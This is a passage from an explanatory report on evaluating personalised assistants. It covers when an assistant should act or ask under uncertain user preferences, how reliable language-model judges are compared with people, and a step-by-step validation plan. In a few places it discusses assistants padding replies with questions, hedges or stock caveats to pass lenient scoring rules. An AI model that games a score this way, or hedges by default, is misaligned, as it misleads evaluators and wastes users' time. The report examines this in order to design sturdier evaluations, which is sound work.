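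It is less clear that the models learned to adapt. Both averages are almost the same as the 66.7% an assistant would get by always hedging. The added reward should discourage constant hedging, because annotators rarely chose it for established preferences. But the paper doesn't break down the scores after training by state, so readers can't tell whether the models became more selective or just more cautious.

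### Replies that act and ask at once

Many replies combined strategies, and about 90% included some acting, whatever the evidence. For example, "The Sichuan place has a table at 7:00, or would you prefer something milder?" both acts and asks, but the main score counts only the reply's dominant strategy. This could penalise an assistant for offering something useful along with its question.

An appendix gives the results under two other rules. These are averages of the eight models' scores.

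| Rule | A reply passes if | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | It uses only acceptable strategies | 38.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Dominant | Its main strategy is acceptable | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Lenient | It uses any acceptable strategy | 90.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The main finding holds even under the lenient rule. The score still falls by 42 points when a preference is uncertain, and more than half of the replies contain no question, check or hedge. The choice of rule does affect the size of the failure, since about 11% of replies under uncertainty included an acceptable strategy and failed only because something else dominated the reply.

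The lenient rule also has a weakness, because an assistant could pass in every state by adding a question to every reply. The strict scores suggest that models do something like this, since most of their replies included something other than acting even when the user's preference was established. Dey and colleagues report that the models added questions and hedges at a similar rate in all three states, so many of these questions may not have depended on what the models knew about the user's preference.

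The annotators chose between single strategies, so none of the three rules has been tested against what people think of mixed replies. The simulated user's judgements also sometimes differed from the main score. Under uncertainty, the simulated user accepted 66% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and only 52% of those from GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 used an acceptable strategy more often.

### Scoring a suggestion that states its assumption

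OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, often recommends a mixed reply, in which the assistant attempts the request and mentions what information would help. The exceptions are when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another Rochester.

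In another of its examples, a user asks for the Giants' roster. The assistant may give the San Francisco baseball team's roster if its memory shows that she is a fan. Giving that roster without such evidence, and without mentioning the other Giants teams, counts as a violation even if she meant that team.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant should act when one option suits every preference the user might have, and ask when each preference can be met but no single option suits them all. If a restaurant serves both spicy and mild dishes, the assistant can suggest it without asking about the user's ulcer. A scoring rule that forbids acting under uncertainty would wrongly mark this suggestion as a failure.

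The assistant can also give conditional advice and let the user apply the missing fact. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), a study of assistants for patients, experts often handled missing information by giving guidance that depended on something the patient could observe. An assistant recommending dinner could similarly say, "If spicy food still suits you, the Sichuan place has a table; otherwise try the Cantonese one."

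A scoring rule should credit such replies without rewarding every vague caveat. Here is one way to score four replies to the user who used to love Sichuan food and has since mentioned an ulcer.

| Reply | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I've booked the Sichuan place you love." | None | It treats the old preference as current and commits her to it |
| "I've booked the Sichuan place, assuming you can still eat spicy food." | Some, if she can cancel free of charge | She can correct the assumption, but only after the booking |
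| "I'd try the Cantonese place, though tastes vary. Shall I book it?" | Some | It waits for her approval, but the caveat doesn't tell her what to correct |
| "I'd try the Cantonese place, assuming the ulcer rules out spicy food. Shall I book it?" | Full | It names the assumption and its basis, and she can correct it before anything happens |

The designer should then let the conversation continue and score the final booking separately, deducting points for any time the user spends on corrections. Correcting a wrong assumption in one reply takes the user about as much time as answering a question would have. This method works only if the simulated user reliably objects to false assumptions, and the one in the CAPE experiments did not.

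If the user accepts the Cantonese place, the record should show that she agreed to this booking. It shouldn't list mild food as an expressed preference unless she confirmed that too, since she may just like that restaurant. The designer should also include requests where the preference is already settled and give no credit for caveats there, so that an assistant can't raise its score by adding "assuming you still like this" to every reply.

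## Checking automated scores against real people

Most of the scores in the preceding tests came from language model judges. Such a score can be misleading if the test's designer gave the judge the wrong information for the purpose, or if the judge misinterpreted the right information.

### What a judge should see

Suppose the user who nearly always chose Sichuan food now has an ulcer and wants mild food, but hasn't told the assistant about either change. If the assistant books a Sichuan restaurant, it has acted reasonably but still served her badly.

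A judge scoring whether the assistant acted reasonably should see only what the assistant could see: the history, the current conversation and any search results. A judge who knew about the ulcer might think the booking was careless. To score whether the booking served her, the judge needs the hidden profile and a record of what the assistant did. It is best to run the two judgments separately and publish both.

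A single score can easily mix what the assistant knows about the user with how well it uses that knowledge. *PersonaLens* (2025) gives the judge the user's profile, but gives the assistant all, part or none of it. With none, the assistant may score low only because it lacked information.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a program and a simulated user judged the same response differently. Simulated users put 74 web tasks into their own words, sometimes adding conditions. One older user, who was hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the assistant sent anything. The model MiniMax M3 stopped before sending the offer. The simulated user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the program compared the website's final state with the original instruction, which the assistant had never seen, and recorded a failure.

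In 1,230 runs, an assistant scored lower on a user's version of a task than on the original instruction. In 11.2% of these runs, the assistant had stopped as the user had asked. Conversely, of 646 runs that met every requirement of the original task, 25.9% got a rating of 3 or lower.

The simulated user's rating is also an imperfect measure, because the model playing the user still has the original instruction when it gives the rating. It can also mistake a failure for a success. In 800 runs where the assistant failed to complete an action, the simulated users at first judged that 56% had succeeded, and 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. A judge of whether the assistant served the user therefore needs to see the outcome as well as the assistant's account of it.

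### PersEvalBench: testing the judges themselves

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that sees only the dialogue can tell good uses of a user's history from bad ones. Each of its 403 scenarios has a good reply and a reply with one planted error. The judge reads one reply at a time and decides whether it uses the history properly, too little or too much.

Two graduate students did the same task on 100 of the scenarios. The table gives the share of errors recognised. Kimi K2.5 had the best published result for each kind of error.

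| Planted error | Example | People (average) | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring relevant information (36 scenarios) | Recommending a gym's nutrition station for a child with a severe peanut allergy | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| Using information that doesn't apply (40) | Bringing up the user's own policy as a holiday-rental host when she asks about a restaurant's cancellation terms | 56.3% | 70.0% |
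| Using outdated information or giving it the wrong weight (24) | Insisting on online courses after the user has said that hybrid ones are fine | 81.3% | 70.8% |

The gap in the first row is large enough to be real, but 36 scenarios are too few to measure its size precisely. Kimi's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 78%. The study used five judges, but the public version omits Claude Opus 4.6's individual results, so 63.9% is the best of the four judges with published results.

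Recognition rates also mean little without false-alarm rates. On the full benchmark, a judge that labelled every reply as overusing the history would recognise 67.7% of the errors, slightly more than any published judge, but it would also reject every good reply. In the shared sample, Kimi rejected 26% of the good replies and the students rejected 5.5%.

The students missed almost half of the errors in the second row, so they were an imperfect standard. Some of those errors may bother only a designer. In one, a restaurant recommendation includes a harmless comparison with the user's rule about concerts.

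Judges often noticed a problem but mistook it for the opposite one. When a reply ignored relevant information, they said 26.6% of the time that it had used the history too much. A developer who trusted that verdict would make the assistant rely on the history less, when it should rely on it more.

### Why highlighting the evidence helped little

Liu and colleagues also marked the relevant turns in the history for the judges. This raised each published judge's recognition rate by only 1.5 to 4 points.

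This seems to be because the judges had usually found the evidence already. The researchers read the explanations for all 173 verdicts that got the direction backwards, and every one cited real evidence from the history. The judges went wrong in deciding whether, how widely or how strongly that evidence applied. In the example about courses, the user first calls online study "non-negotiable" and later says in passing that hybrid is fine. Highlighting both remarks doesn't tell the judge that the later one now applies.

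In a test on 50 scenarios, deleting the turns about the relevant preference from the conversation history raised the judges' false alarm rate from 12.4% to 67.6%, while deleting the same number of unrelated turns barely changed it. Giving the judges only the relevant turns also produced more false alarms than highlighting those turns in the full history, mostly because the judges lacked the surrounding conversation that showed why a reply was appropriate. A judge should therefore get the whole history where possible.

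When the judges saw both replies side by side, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the good one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs. However, a side-by-side comparison can't show whether either reply is acceptable, and replies from two real assistants rarely differ by exactly one planted error.

### When judges and people agree

Agreement was much closer in other checks. Ning and colleagues found that their judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria in a sample of 100 runs. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge favoured the same response as people in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90.1% agreement on 419 pairs.

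These results are compatible with PersEvalBench's because they come from an easier task. The people and the judge had the same written criteria or profile, so nobody had to work out from a long conversation which preferences applied. The checks show that a model can compare a reply with a list of preferences, but not that the list contains what a user cares about.

### Interviews about a research tool

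In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (March 2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues looked for what such lists leave out. They studied MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it.

The tool did well in tests with synthetic users and a model judge. For example, the judge found that 97.1% of the best model's statements about a researcher did not contradict the papers they cited. After a preliminary study with five computer scientists, the team then interviewed 21 others for 90 minutes each. The participants brought their own papers and questions and were satisfied with 73% of what they rated.

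Their complaints revealed nine common problems that the earlier tests had missed. Some profiles used the wrong terms for a researcher's field. Others turned something true of one paper into a general trait, so a statement could agree with its source and still describe the person poorly. Some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much.

Balepur and colleagues next asked four model judges to predict whether a participant had been satisfied. The judges had the same material as the participants, a definition of each problem and six examples. None did significantly better than always choosing the more common answer.

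That is a poor result, but it doesn't prove that the judges' verdicts were useless. The test set had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right 66.7% of the time. A judge that caught 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged 30% of the liked ones would have the same accuracy, although its verdicts would contain useful information. The tests were also small, because only about 280 of the 1,044 ratings were negative and the researchers divided these among many problems.

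All the participants were computer scientists using one tool, so the 73% and the list of problems may not apply to restaurant bookings. Twenty-one people are enough to find unexpected problems, but not to estimate how common they are among users generally. Nobody had tried to measure the nine problems before, and some of them could now become automated tests.

### When personalising does not improve the answer

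Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked whether people find personalised answers better. They took facts about real users from public chatbot conversations and paired them with new requests. Five models answered each request with and without the facts that annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators compared the two answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference.

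The human raters judged the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Their average rating was 3.18, so personalising still helped slightly overall. The five models, acting as judges, gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 to 4.02.

Some judges seemed to reward visible personalisation. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", while the annotators hardly cared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead marked such answers down.

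The judges' ratings correlated only 0.11 to 0.38 with the average human rating. But the annotators' ratings correlated only 0.33 with one another, so much of the difficulty comes from the question itself. None of the annotators was the user whose facts the models had used, and the requests came from a different collection. The study therefore shows that models and outside readers disagree, but not which of them is closer to what the users would have said.

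Outside readers may be a weak standard for personalisation in general. In a small sample in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), two people judging on a user's behalf agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on ordinary prompts and 40.0% on personalised ones.

Agreement between models is no substitute for checking scores against people. When Zhang, Liu and August asked models and annotators which facts were relevant to a request, the models agreed with one another more than the annotators agreed among themselves. But the models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while the annotators marked only about 20%. Tsaknakis and colleagues had other models check whether their judge followed its instructions, but this doesn't show whether people would have reached the same verdicts.

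### What simulation does better

Simulated users are still needed. Inventing a user lets researchers set her true preference and protects real people's privacy. Even public conversations, such as those Zhang, Liu and August used, can contain sensitive details. Simulation can also reveal errors that people overlook, as the students in PersEvalBench did.

Simulation is also repeatable. Li, Cao and colleagues gave nine models the same tasks and simulated users, then reran one model, changing one thing at a time. A real person can't start fresh with each assistant, because once one has asked her about spice, she will already be thinking about it when she uses the next. The simulated users and judges for all 3,330 runs cost an estimated $202, not counting the opening requests. Interviewing 21 people at $30 to $40 an hour costs about $1,000.

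The sensible course is to use simulation for controlled comparisons and real people to check what those comparisons mean.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Suppose two assistants each serve the user well half the time, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of replies from each. If the judge's errors all raise the first assistant's score and lower the second's, the assistants will score 60% and 40%, a 20-point difference due entirely to those errors.

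Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found this problem in simulations. In one case, the judge agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet tests found a "significant" difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's errors on a sample that people have also scored, then correcting for them. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the replies that people accept and 30% of those they reject. If it passes 60% of replies overall, the estimated share that people would accept is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. The published confidence interval should allow for uncertainty in all three figures.

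### A validation plan

The sample sizes and limits below are suggestions, except where they come from Arawjo.

1. Check the answer key before testing any assistant. Three people read the evidence for 100 random questions, without the hidden profile, and say what the user wants or that it is unclear. If the majority misses the intended answer on more than 10, revise the questions before publishing any score. HorizonBench, at 13% in its smaller check, would narrowly fail.
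2. Check the judge on 100 random replies from each assistant. Two people score each reply from exactly the information the judge had, and a third settles disagreements. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per assistant, but with 30, an observed agreement of 90% could mean a true rate anywhere from 74% to 97%. Never use these replies to improve the judge's prompt.
3. Test the judge separately on 50 replies that ignore a relevant preference, 50 that use one that doesn't apply and 50 good ones. If it recognises either error 20 points less often than people do, withhold its scores for that error. Do the same if it rejects many more good replies than people do.
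4. Interview about 20 real users to find problems nobody anticipated. Then have about 100 people bring their own requests and compare personalised and generic replies without knowing which is which. Even with 100, a 60–40 split is only just distinguishable from an even one. If they show no preference for the personalised replies, the score may still measure how well an assistant matches listed preferences, but the designer shouldn't present it as evidence that users are better off.
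5. Decide whether the judge is good enough. Arawjo's measure is the squared correlation between its scores and people's. Below 0.2, drop the judge and publish only the human scores. Above 0.4, the judge adds useful precision, and in between it adds little. All five judges in the study by Zhang, Liu and August would fail, since even a correlation of 0.38 gives only 0.14 when squared.
6. Correct every score that remains, however good the agreement, and publish the judge's exact model and prompt, how often people agreed with each other, and the corrected interval. If the interval for the difference between two assistants includes zero, don't rank one above the other.
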